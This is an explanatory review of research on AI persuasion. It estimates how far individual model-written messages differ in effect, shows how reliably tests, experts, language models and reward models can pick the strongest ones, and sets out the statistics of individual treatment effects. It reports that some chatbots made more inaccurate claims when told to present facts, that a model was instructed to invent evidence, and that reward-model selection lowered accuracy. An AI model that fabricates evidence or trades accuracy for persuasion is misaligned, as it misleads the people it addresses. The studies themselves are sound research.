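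Messages can differ widely in persuasive effect even when general rules about what persuades are weak. Suppose that stories are on average 1 pp more persuasive than other messages, and that true effects have a standard deviation of 3.4 pp within each group. A randomly chosen story then beats a randomly chosen non-story only 58 percent of the time, and in an even mix of the two, form accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in true effects. The rule "tell a story" is of little use here, even though the best messages are far more persuasive than the average one. A meta-analysis comparing stories with other formats estimates the 1 pp average difference but not the 3.4 pp standard deviation within each group.

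The wide prediction intervals suggest that individual messages differ in persuasive effect. Most of the experiments in the review used a single message to represent each form. When stories do better in one experiment but not in the next, part of the reason may be that the first used a good story and the second a poor one. Topics and audiences also changed from study to study, so these intervals don't directly measure the spread across messages. Tests of website designs show a starker contrast between average and spread. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 experiments in which the average effect was practically zero, at −0.001 standard deviations, while the effects had a standard deviation of 0.043.

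The same caution applies to experiments that compare kinds of AI persuasion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic messages written by language models with messages customized to the reader and with interactive ones meant to make people think harder about the issue. The three conditions were about equally persuasive, and neither customization nor interaction was clearly better than a generic message. These results compare averages, so individual messages within any condition could still differ widely in persuasive effect.

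### Messages, models and issues

The single-message experiment with 24 models gives the most direct estimate of how much messages written by language models truly differ in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same kind of meta-analysis as Hewitt and colleagues, but divided the true variation into parts for messages (τ = 3.42 pp), issues (2.32 pp) and models (0.98 pp). Messages account for about 65 percent of the total variance, issues for 30 percent and models for 5 percent.

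The 0.98 pp figure for models is the variation that remains between models of the same size, because the analysis had already accounted for size. Researchers measure size in parameters, the numerical settings that a model acquires in training. The models in the experiment ranged from 70 million parameters to at least 300 billion, and on the fitted line that range corresponds to a difference of about 10.5 pp. So it matters a great deal whether the sender uses a tiny model or a large one, but much less which large one they use.

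Among capable models, picking a better message increases persuasion more than switching to a bigger model. On the fitted line, ten times as many parameters add 2.9 percentage points, less than one standard deviation of message effects. Another curve fits the data better and flattens out sooner. It predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 percentage points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, and it concerns single messages by models not trained to persuade.

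Messages also shifted opinion more on some issues than on others. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report a relatively small average effect on affirmative action and a much larger one on the privatization of veterans' healthcare, where larger models also had a greater advantage. They suggest that people are easier to persuade on issues that get less attention. Whether model size matters more on some issues depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or relative to the average effect. If doubling a model's size adds 1 percentage point on an issue where the average effect is large and 0.5 where it is small, the relative gains could still be the same.

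A sender can usually choose the message but not the issue, so they can gain little from the spread across issues. The spread matters more to evaluators, because a model's average effect depends on which issues they include. With ten issues and a spread of 2.32 pp, the choice of issues alone gives the average a standard error of about 0.73 pp. The confidence interval for the average effect of 5.77 pp, from 4.07 to 7.48, implies a total standard error of about 0.87 pp. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from having only ten issues, and recruiting more people would hardly reduce it. The researchers also chose issues on which earlier work had found opinions to be changeable and not already near either end of the scale. A random sample of political issues might have a lower average and a wider spread.

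Selection also affected the human side of the comparison. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, but there were only ten of these, one per issue, and all had proved persuasive in an earlier study. The three messages per issue from each model were unselected, so the comparison does not fairly test what a user could achieve by choosing among a model's messages.

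### Whether the spread holds for the strongest models

The 3.42 pp figure covers all 24 models, some of which could barely do the task. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. They estimated that models averaging 2 points or less did not persuade anyone. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, the two strongest commercial models in the experiment, scored the full 3 points. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers found that model size was no longer significantly associated with persuasion. The preprint presented this as evidence that larger models persuade better only because they complete the task more reliably. The published article calls this a possible explanation, because the scores were not randomly assigned.

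Messages that fail at the task may also inflate τ. The published article reports that the link between model size and persuasion holds when the smallest model, Pythia-70M, is excluded. But that check concerns the average effect, and the article gives no separate τ for the two commercial models.

A rough calculation suggests that the small models influence the 3.42 less than their numbers imply. The 14 smallest wrote 420 of the 720 messages, but each of these had only about 12 readers, compared with about 80 for each message by the four largest models. In a standard likelihood-based estimate of τ², the information that a message contributes is proportional to

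1 / (τ² + SE²)².

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the four largest models provide about 56 percent of the information about τ², and the 14 smallest provide only about 17 percent. The same assumptions give a 95 percent confidence interval for τ of roughly 2.9 to 4.0. The published interval is 2.86 to 3.98, so this calculation is probably close to the one in the published analysis.

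Failed messages are therefore unlikely to explain the whole spread. Suppose τ were only 2 pp for the four largest models. The other twenty would then need a τ of about 4.7 pp to produce the combined estimate of 3.42. That could happen if, say, 40 percent of their messages had no effect and the rest averaged 9 pp. This is possible, but it would require many failures, and the same models would also have to produce successful messages, because the analysis attributes a model's overall weakness to its size or to the model itself.

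There is another reason to think 3.42 pp is too high for a user who asks one model for many messages on one issue. The analysis has terms for messages, models and issues, but none for a model that does unusually well on a particular issue. If Claude-3-Opus were especially good at defending foreign aid, all three of its messages on foreign aid would benefit, and the analysis would count this as variation between messages. The user can't gain from it by generating more messages, because they would all have the same advantage.

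A τ between 2 and 3.4 pp therefore seems reasonable for the large models in that experiment, though the lower figure is only a guess. With perfect selection, the message chosen from a hundred would beat the average by 8.6 pp if τ is 3.42 pp, but by 5.0 pp if τ is 2 pp.

The experiment took place in the spring of 2024, and several newer generations have since replaced even the strongest of its 24 models. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have largely shifted to conversations, and they mainly compare models, instructions or kinds of message instead of estimating how much individual outputs vary in persuasiveness.

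The instructions could have the opposite effect on τ. For the 2024 estimate, Hackenburg and colleagues used only three plain requests, which differed slightly in wording. A user who asked for a personal story in one draft, a list of statistics in the next and a reply to the strongest objection in a third would probably get messages that differ more in their effects, even from a very consistent model. An estimate of τ therefore depends on both the model and the instructions it received.

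## How well the most persuasive outputs can be identified

A large spread of true effects is of little use to a sender who cannot tell strong messages from weak ones. The selector accuracy r measures how well a sender can tell them apart. Researchers can calculate the accuracy of an experiment from its size and τ, but for experts, members of the public and trained models, they have to measure accuracy by comparing predictions with experimental results.

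### Choosing by experiment

For a randomized test, the correlation between messages' measured and true persuasive effects is r = τ / √(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error of each measured effect. The same test can therefore be excellent at picking out the most persuasive messages when their effects differ a lot, and poor at it when they hardly differ.

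The ads from the 2020 US presidential race are a hard case, with an average effect of 0.85 pp, a τ of 0.34 pp and 717 respondents per ad. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error for one ad is then 30/√717, or 1.12 pp. (The ads share a control group, whose error raises or lowers all the scores together and so does not affect the ranking.) This gives

r = 0.34 / √(0.34² + 1.12²) = 0.29.

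Suppose a campaign tests ten such ads and airs the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.17 pp, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to have an effect of about 2.65 pp. Its expected true effect is only 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.34 × 1.54, or 1.0 pp. The winner therefore appears to be about three times as effective as the average ad, but is probably only about 18 percent more effective.

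Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can happen even when the experiment has no mistakes. Each of the ten estimates is unbiased on its own, but the highest is likely to have been raised by chance, and that increase does not carry over to the next audience. The table repeats the calculation for the model-written messages in the 24-model experiment, with the same number of respondents.

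| | Campaign ads | Model-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect (μ) | 0.85 pp | 5.77 pp |
| Spread of true effects (τ) | 0.34 pp | 3.42 pp |
| Accuracy of the test (r) | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Apparent effect of the best of 10 | 2.65 pp | 11.3 pp |
| Expected true effect of the best of 10 | 1.0 pp | 10.8 pp |
| Real share of the apparent advantage | 8% | 90% |

The winner's curse almost disappears with the larger spread. A test also needs far fewer respondents to reach an accuracy of 0.71, about 77 per message if τ is 3.42 pp compared with about 7,800 if τ is 0.34 pp.

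When the total number of respondents is fixed, testing more messages can make the choice worse. If the campaign spreads its 7,170 respondents over 50 ads instead of ten, the expected gain over an average ad falls from 0.15 to 0.10 pp, because each ad has only 143 respondents. For the model-written messages, the same change raises the expected gain from 5.0 to 6.2 pp.

Unequal sample sizes also make it harder to identify the most persuasive message. In the 24-model experiment, messages by the 14 smallest models had standard errors of roughly 7 pp, compared with roughly 3 pp for messages by the four largest. The highest-scoring of the small models' 420 messages would score about 24 pp above their average, while the highest-scoring of the large models' 120 messages would score only about 11 pp above theirs. Someone who picked the message with the highest score would probably get one from a weak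 model that scored high partly by luck.

Shrinking each estimate toward the mean, as described earlier, corrects for this because the noisiest estimates shrink the most. It lowers the winning ad's estimate from 2.65 pp to a more realistic 1.0 pp. Testing the winner again on new people gives an unbiased estimate without any assumption about τ, but it requires more participants.

### Experts and the public

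Campaigns cannot test every draft, so they often rely on experienced people to judge which messages will persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate those judgements are, using 172 written messages on 21 issues, including marijuana legalization, student debt and border security. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts.

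To measure how persuasive each message was, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or nothing, and asked all of them for their opinions, which gave 67,215 observations. Then 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions of the messages' effects, and 21,247 laypeople made 63,442. Of the practitioners, 91 percent said they were directly involved in developing messages.

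Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. Laypeople overestimated the messages' effects, but Broockman and colleagues found that, after adjusting for this, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Very experienced practitioners and experts on the issue were no more accurate. The result fits the earlier finding that hardly any feature of a campaign ad consistently predicts its effect across elections.

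Noise in the experiment may hide some of people's ability to predict which messages persuade. The 67,215 observations include the control group, so each message had fewer than 390 readers on average. With a standard deviation of 30 points, each message's estimated effect therefore has a standard error of at least 1.5 pp on average. If τ were 1 pp, even the predictions of a judge who knew every true effect would have a correlation of at most 0.55 with the estimates. Noise also narrows the measured gap between practitioners and laypeople, but with more than 86,000 predictions, a large advantage for practitioners should still have been visible.

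The messages were also hard for the practitioners to rank. Politicians and advocacy groups had already chosen to publish them, so the worst drafts were probably missing. Experts may be better at rejecting a hopeless draft than at choosing between two competent ones, and a sender choosing among a hundred drafts from a language model needs to do both.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* seems to contradict this result. In that study, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. All three groups overestimated the effects, but the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. The two studies may be compatible, since a group can be more accurate because it exaggerates less, without ranking the messages any better. Someone who overestimates every effect by 5 percentage points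 makes large errors but still ranks the messages correctly, which is enough to select the most persuasive one.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model can judge thousands of drafts for little money, so even moderate accuracy would be useful to a sender. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report the most impressive result in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They gathered 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and asked GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each condition. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments were published only after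 GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered their results.

Putting 0.85 into the formula for best-of-N selection would be a mistake, because the correlation pools effects from 70 experiments, some with much larger effects than others. Suppose that 72 percent of the variance in effects lies between experiments. A forecaster who knew the average effect of each experiment, but not which treatment within it worked best, would then reach a correlation of √0.72, or 0.85. But this forecaster's r would be zero for a sender choosing among messages on one issue. GPT-4 may well do better than that within experiments, but the pooled correlation doesn't measure how well it does there.

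*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) raises the same concern about pooled correlations and compares the predictions of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for the task) with the results of two field experiments on vaccination. The interventions ranged from informational nudges to cash payments. The models did not reproduce how these interventions changed behaviour, and adding their predictions to the human data improved precision no more than a simple regression on four items did. Vaccination is harder to predict than a survey answer, so this is a stricter test than choosing a persuasive text.

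Small forecast errors can mislead in a similar way. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used language models to forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers, based on researchers' preregistered plans. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the forecasts had small errors across many kinds of intervention. But a forecast of 0.85 percentage points for every presidential ad in 2020 would typically be wrong by only about 0.34 percentage points, and it would not help anyone choose an ad.

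Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, tested five language models on a task closer to what a selector has to do. They used pairs of replies from Change My View, an internet forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Both replies in a pair came from the same discussion, but only one had changed the original poster's mind. The models had to pick that reply in 807 pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

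Given a simple prompt to score each reply separately, the models picked the more persuasive reply in 54 to 62 percent of pairs. The best method, training a small classifier on the models' scores for six persuasion strategies, reached 64.5 percent. When the models were given both replies together, they tended to prefer the second regardless of content.

A rough conversion makes these percentages comparable with r. If scores and true effects follow a joint bell curve, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

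1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Accuracies of 54 and 62 percent then correspond to r values of about 0.12 and 0.37, and 64.5 percent corresponds to about 0.44. With a τ between 2 and 3.4 pp, a selector with an r of 0.44 would gain 2.2 to 3.8 pp by choosing among a hundred messages. The conversion is approximate because the pairs were not random and each outcome depended on one person, who may have been unusually ready to change their mind. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

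Labruna and colleagues also predicted how much people would donate to charity after a conversation. Their trained method had a typical error of 4.63, compared with 102 or more for language models given a plain request. Much of this improvement could come from learning the size of an ordinary donation, so the lower error is again weak evidence that the method can rank one conversation above another.

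### A selector tested on people

The studies so far compare predictions with existing results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* went further by having participants talk to chatbots whose replies a trained selector had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which brings the count to 76,977 when repeat visits are included. The studies used 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and covered 707 political stances.

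Participants first answered three questions about how much they agreed with a stance and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned them a model and one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values, or present facts and evidence. They also randomized whether the model received information about the participant, which made only a small difference. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and participants then answered the same three questions again. The control group mostly talked to a chatbot about a subject such as cats or office work.

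Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive, by 2.94 pp for GPT-4o and 3.60 pp for GPT-4.5. The messages had effects of 6.1 pp for GPT-4o and 6.9 pp for GPT-4.5. Some of the effect was still present a month later.

The second study compared two ways of using data from earlier conversations to make open models more persuasive. One was to train the models to imitate 9,270 conversations after which people had changed their minds more than expected. This added 0.26 pp, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other was to use the trained selector described earlier, known as a reward model, which added 2.32 pp.

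Imitation may have failed because of the winner's curse. Since a large change of opinion may have more to do with the participant than with the chatbot, a collection of the most successful conversations contains many that succeeded by luck. The reward model learned from both successful and unsuccessful conversations, so much of the luck could average out.

The table gives the persuasive effect of each model with and without the selector, compared with the control group. The selector chose from 12 candidates per turn in study 2 and 20 in study 3.

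| Model | Study | Without selector (pp) | With selector (pp) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
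| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |

The selector clearly made both open models more persuasive. The commercial models gained little on average, and the estimates for individual models are imprecise, with margins of error of roughly 0.9 pp or more. Choosing a better model often increased persuasiveness more than adding the selector did. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in the later stages of training.

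### Why the commercial models gained less

The formula for best-of-N selection shows roughly how small the selector's advantage was at each turn. If the gains from single replies add up over a seven-turn conversation, the open models' total gain of 2.32 pp is 0.33 pp per turn. The best of 12 draws is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so r × τ for a single reply is about 0.20 pp. The same calculation gives about 0.06 pp, or about a third as much, for the commercial models in study 3, which gained 0.80 pp with 20 candidates.

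Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation, that commercial models' replies vary less, is plausible because companies train their chatbots at length to answer in a particular way. But more persuasive models do not necessarily give less varied replies. In study 3, the two most persuasive models gained the most from selection, although the margins of error are too wide to support a firm conclusion.

To support their explanation, the researchers cite a supplementary chart showing the average standard deviation of the reward model's scores for each chatbot. But the spread of a selector's scores is different from the spread of the replies' true effects. If a selector's predictions are right on average, its scores have a standard deviation of r × τ, where r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. A selector that cannot tell good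 replies from bad ones should predict nearly the same effect for all of them, however much they really differ. A narrow spread of scores could therefore mean that either τ or r is small. If the scores are not well calibrated, their spread is even harder to interpret.

If commercial models' replies are almost equally persuasive, a better selector would gain little, and the chatbot's average effect is close to its best under the same instructions. If the replies do differ in persuasiveness and this selector failed to detect it, a future selector could find persuasive replies that current evaluations miss. To tell which is true, researchers would need to estimate τ directly by giving the same reply to many people. This is hard in a conversation, where each reply answers a particular person, but much easier with single messages.

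### Facts, persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for what the more persuasive conversations had in common, using GPT-4o to find 466,769 checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The more claims a set of instructions led the models to make, the more persuasive the models tended to be. Across the eight sets of instructions, the correlation was 0.77 (with a wide 95 percent interval of 0.09 to 0.99), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and for 75 percent among the commercial models.

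These figures are averages for whole conditions, meaning a model with its instructions and training. They do not show how well the number of claims would predict which of two replies by the same model is more persuasive. The number of claims also seems to explain only part of the selector's effect. The selector led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that would add about 0.35 pp, or 15 percent of the 2.32 pp they gained. The rest may come from better claims or from qualities unrelated to facts.

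*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no such link in one analysis. Attitudes changed almost as much in conversations where the chatbot cited explicit sources, evidence and numbers as in others, with a difference of 0.007 (95 percent interval −0.013 to 0.026). Calls to action had a much stronger association with attitude change, at 0.379. These comparisons are between conversations that took different courses, and a chatbot may call for action mainly when the other person already agrees. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions, so their evidence on the effect of asking for facts is stronger, though the instructions could have changed more than the number of claims.

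The extra facts were often wrong. A version of GPT-4o with access to web search rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to present information, only 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in study 2, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent. The selector also lowered the share for the open models by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation training raised it by 4.89 points without making the models more persuasive.

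The evidence suggests that false claims do not persuade better than true ones. In study 2, the researchers told Llama3.1-405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information instructions, but its effect was 0.73 pp lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Conditions with more inaccurate claims did not persuade better in any of the studies once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making so many claims.

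### The most persuasive configuration

The estimate of 15.9 percentage points for the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personalization had to avoid the winner's curse. The experiments tested a great many combinations, some with few participants. If the researchers had reported the combination with the highest average, they would have picked one that scored high partly by chance and overstated its effect.

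Instead, they trained a statistical model on one part of the data and used it to predict which conversations in the other part would be most persuasive. They repeated this until every conversation had a prediction that did not depend on its own result. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and calculated their actual effect. Because a conversation's own result did not affect whether it was selected, the estimate should not suffer from the winner's curse. With only 500 conversations, though, it is still uncertain by perhaps 1.5 pp either way.

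Among people who initially disagreed with the stance, the effect was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp for the average condition. The chatbots in these conversations made 22.5 checkable claims on average, four times as many as usual, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent overall.

The 15.9 pp figure is a measured average for a group of the strongest configurations, not an upper limit. It excludes combinations the researchers did not try and models released after the spring of 2025.

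### When more candidates make the choice worse

The formula for best-of-N selection assumes that a higher score always means a higher expected effect, so even a weak selector does slightly better with each additional candidate message. This assumption may fail for a real selector's highest scores. The selector learned from ordinary messages, and among thousands of candidates it may give the highest scores to unusual ones whose effect it overestimates. Researchers call this over-optimization. It can make the chosen message worse than a random one, whereas the winner's curse only reduces the gain from selection.

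An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 99 percent of a model's messages have an average effect of 5.77 pp and a τ of 3.42 pp, and that a selector judges them with an accuracy of 0.5. The other 1 percent are so full of statistics that they are unreadable. They persuade nobody, but the selector rewards statistics and scores these messages above every ordinary one.

| Number of candidates | Chance of at least one unreadable message | Expected effect of the chosen message |
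|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.7 pp |
| 10 | 10% | 7.6 pp |
| 20 | 18% | 7.3 pp |
| 100 | 63% | 3.7 pp |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 pp |

The sender does best with about ten candidates. With a hundred, the chosen message is on average worse than a random one, and with a thousand it is almost certainly useless. Yet the selector would do reasonably well in an ordinary evaluation. Across all messages, its scores correlate with the true effects at about 0.40, and the formula would predict an effect of 9.1 pp for the best of a hundred. The correlation is misleading because it mostly reflects how the selector ranks typical messages, while the sender uses only the top-ranked one.

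To learn what selection from many candidates can achieve, an evaluator therefore has to test the chosen outputs on people, because the selector's accuracy on typical outputs is not enough. Repeating the test at several values of N would show whether the gain levels off or reverses. This problem does not arise in the same way when the selector is itself a randomized test with the same number of people per message, since an unreadable message would do badly in that test.

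Hackenburg and colleagues tested the chosen replies on people, but only with 12 and 20 candidates per turn. For the two chatbots in both studies, the difference was larger with 20 candidates than with 12, rising from −0.15 to +0.27 pp for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and from +0.06 to +1.27 pp for GPT-4.5. Neither shows signs of over-optimization, though the margins of error are wide and the studies differed in other ways. The experiments do not show how the same selector would perform with hundreds or thousands of candidates.

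## How far people differ in how much they are moved

A chatbot that shifts opinion by 10 percentage points on average may have moved everyone by 10 points, or it may have moved one person in ten by 100 points and the other nine not at all. The difference might not matter to a campaign trying to raise average support, but it matters a great deal to anyone worried that chatbots completely change the beliefs of a few users.

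Researchers cannot settle this by looking at each person, since they see only one of the two answers that person could give.

### Three explanations for the same data

Suppose ten people would give the answers in the top row of this table if they read nothing. The other rows show three ways a message could change their answers, each with an average effect of 10 percentage points.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
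|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the message | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Everyone moves 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| One person moves 100 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Nine move 20, one moves −80 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 10 |

In all three cases, the ten answers with the message are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, so a standard experiment would produce the same data for each, even with a million participants.

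Some researchers report quantile treatment effects to show more than the average. A quantile treatment effect is a quantile of the answers with the message minus the same quantile of the answers without it. In the table, every quantile treatment effect is 10 points. But if one person moved by 100 points and nobody else moved, the median of the individual effects is 0 and the largest is 100. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) also distinguishes quantile treatment effects from the quantiles of individual effects, and adds that experiments do not in general identify the latter, even with unlimited data.

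A quantile treatment effect describes a particular person only if the treatment keeps people in the same order, as *Estimating quantile treatment effect on the original scale of the outcome variable* (2023) explains in a study of treatments for the common cold. This is a strong assumption for persuasion, because a message that converts its firmest opponents changes the order. Without the assumption, the tails of the two distributions of answers still limit how small or large the average effect on some groups can be. The three people in the table who agree least without the message have an average answer of 10. Even if their answers with the message were the three lowest, they would average 20, so the average effect on them is at least 10 pp.

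### What the answers can rule out

The two sets of answers also limit how many people can have moved a long way. For any threshold δ and any answer y,

share who move by more than δ ≤ 1 − [share answering y or less with the message − share answering below y − δ without it].

To see why, take δ = 10 and y = 30. Three of the ten people answer 30 or less with the message, but only two answer below 20 without it. At least one person must therefore answer 20 or more without the message and 30 or less with it, which is a move of at most 10 points. So at most nine people moved more than 10 points. Everyone may also have moved by exactly 10 points, so the experiment shows only that between 0 and 90 percent of people moved by 20 points or more.

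Statisticians worked out bounds of this kind in the early 1980s. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) corrects a version from 2010 that handled tied values incorrectly. Ties are common in surveys because people tend to answer in round numbers. In the ten-person example, the uncorrected formula would allow all ten people to have moved by 20 points or more, which is impossible if the average is 10.

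Further assumptions narrow the range. If nobody moves in the wrong direction, the share of people who move by at least δ cannot exceed the average effect divided by δ. With an average effect of 10 percentage points, at most half the people could have moved by at least 20 points, and at most a fifth by at least 50.

Researchers can also calculate bounds for particular kinds of people. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) does this for American 401(k) retirement savings plans. It estimates that at most 41.96 percent of people at the 20th percentile of income gained more than $10,000. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) uses people's earlier outcomes to tighten the bounds, which requires assuming a stable relation between their outcomes over time.

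All these bounds also have sampling error. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (2024) deals with it by testing the hypothesis that at most a certain share of participants had effects above a given level. If the data contradict the hypothesis, a larger share did.

### Differences that experiments can estimate

Because the bounds are so wide, most researchers settle for estimating the average effect within groups. Random assignment works within a group just as it does in the whole sample. But group averages can be similar even when effects on individuals differ widely. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and party accounts for 5 percent of their variance, the average effects for supporters of two equally large parties differ by only about 4.5 points.

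Comparing how spread out the answers are can reveal differences without any guess about which groups matter. The variances are related by

variance with the message = variance without it + variance of the effects + 2 × covariance of the effects with the answers without the message.

If the message has the same effect on everyone, the last two terms are zero and the answers are equally spread in both groups. Unequal spreads therefore show that effects differ. If the standard deviation is 25 points without the message and 28 with it, the individual effects must have a standard deviation of at least 3 points. Equal spreads do not show whether effects differ. The spread is the same in every row of the table.

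Asking people for their opinion both before and after is more informative. If one participant goes from 0 to 100 and nine stay put, nobody would mistake this for ten moves of 10 points. Since answers also change for other reasons, researchers need a control group that answers twice as well. If these other changes are unrelated to the effects,

variance of the effects = variance of changes with the message − variance of changes in the control group.

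### How noise creates "highly persuadable" people

Suppose a message moves everyone by exactly 10 points, but each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, because people are distracted or unsure where to put the slider. The change between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points. The table shows how many people would appear to move a long way if the errors follow a bell curve.

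| Apparent change | Control group | Readers, all moved by exactly 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points or more | 8% | 24% |
| 30 points or more | 2% | 8% |
| 40 points or more | 0.2% | 2% |

Nearly a quarter of readers appear to have moved by at least 20 points, and by 28 on average, though the message did not move anyone by as much as 20. These readers are no more persuadable than other readers, so a company that marked them as highly persuadable would be disappointed the next time.

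Subtracting the control group's share still leaves 16 percent, when the true share is zero. Comparing the spread of the changes works better here. The standard deviation is 14.1 points in both groups, so there is no sign that the effects differ from person to person.

Errors in the first rating also make people at the ends of the scale look easier to move. Suppose that true opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who first answers 20 probably rated themselves below their true opinion, and will on average answer 26 the second time without having read anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A researcher without a control group could mistake this rise for evidence that firm opponents are open to persuasion. Control participants who also started at 20 would show the same average rise of 6 points, so comparing the two groups removes it.

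### Similar small effects in 59 experiments

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, looked for differences between groups in an unusually large study. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed US presidential campaign ads to representative samples totaling 34,000 Americans. Participants watched one or two of these ads, or an ad for car insurance, then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. The researchers used the same design in all 59 experiments, so they could compare the 49 ads without differences in method affecting the results.

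On average, the ads moved ratings by 0.049 points in the intended direction. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and for both attack ads and ads promoting a candidate.

Coppock and colleagues also show how easily noise could have misled readers. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidate ratings, readers would have seen one large gain and three losses. Theorists might then have tried to explain those results by features of the ads or of the weeks.

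The effects were similar in absolute size. The ads moved Democrats 0.035 points more than Republicans, with a standard error of 0.035, so the data are compatible with a gap of about 0.10 points, twice the average effect. The estimated standard deviation of true effects on vote choice was 2 percentage points, nearly three times the average. When the researchers also divided participants by party and type of state, a test rejected the hypothesis that the effects on ratings were all equal. Some of the variation came from Democrats responding more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, which is relevant to whether campaigns gain by sending different messages to different groups.

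The experiments make it unlikely that the average effect is small but the effects in some of these groups are large. But Coppock and colleagues also conclude that effectiveness does not vary greatly "from person to person", which comparisons of groups cannot establish. They acknowledge that they did not test whether effects vary with personality, interest in politics or how much people enjoy thinking about arguments.

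### Persuasion in parallel and its critics

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) extends the argument from campaign ads to persuasion about policy in general. Coppock writes that people on both sides of an issue move towards an argument by a similar small amount, typically about 5 percentage points, so the average opinions of the two sides form parallel lines on a chart. He argues against the theory that people twist unwelcome evidence to suit their views, so that an argument can strengthen the opinion it was meant to change.

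The strong form of the hypothesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock considers this easy to refute, since any large enough experiment will find some difference between groups. The weak form is that no group moves in the opposite direction, and none of the book's experiments found a group that did.

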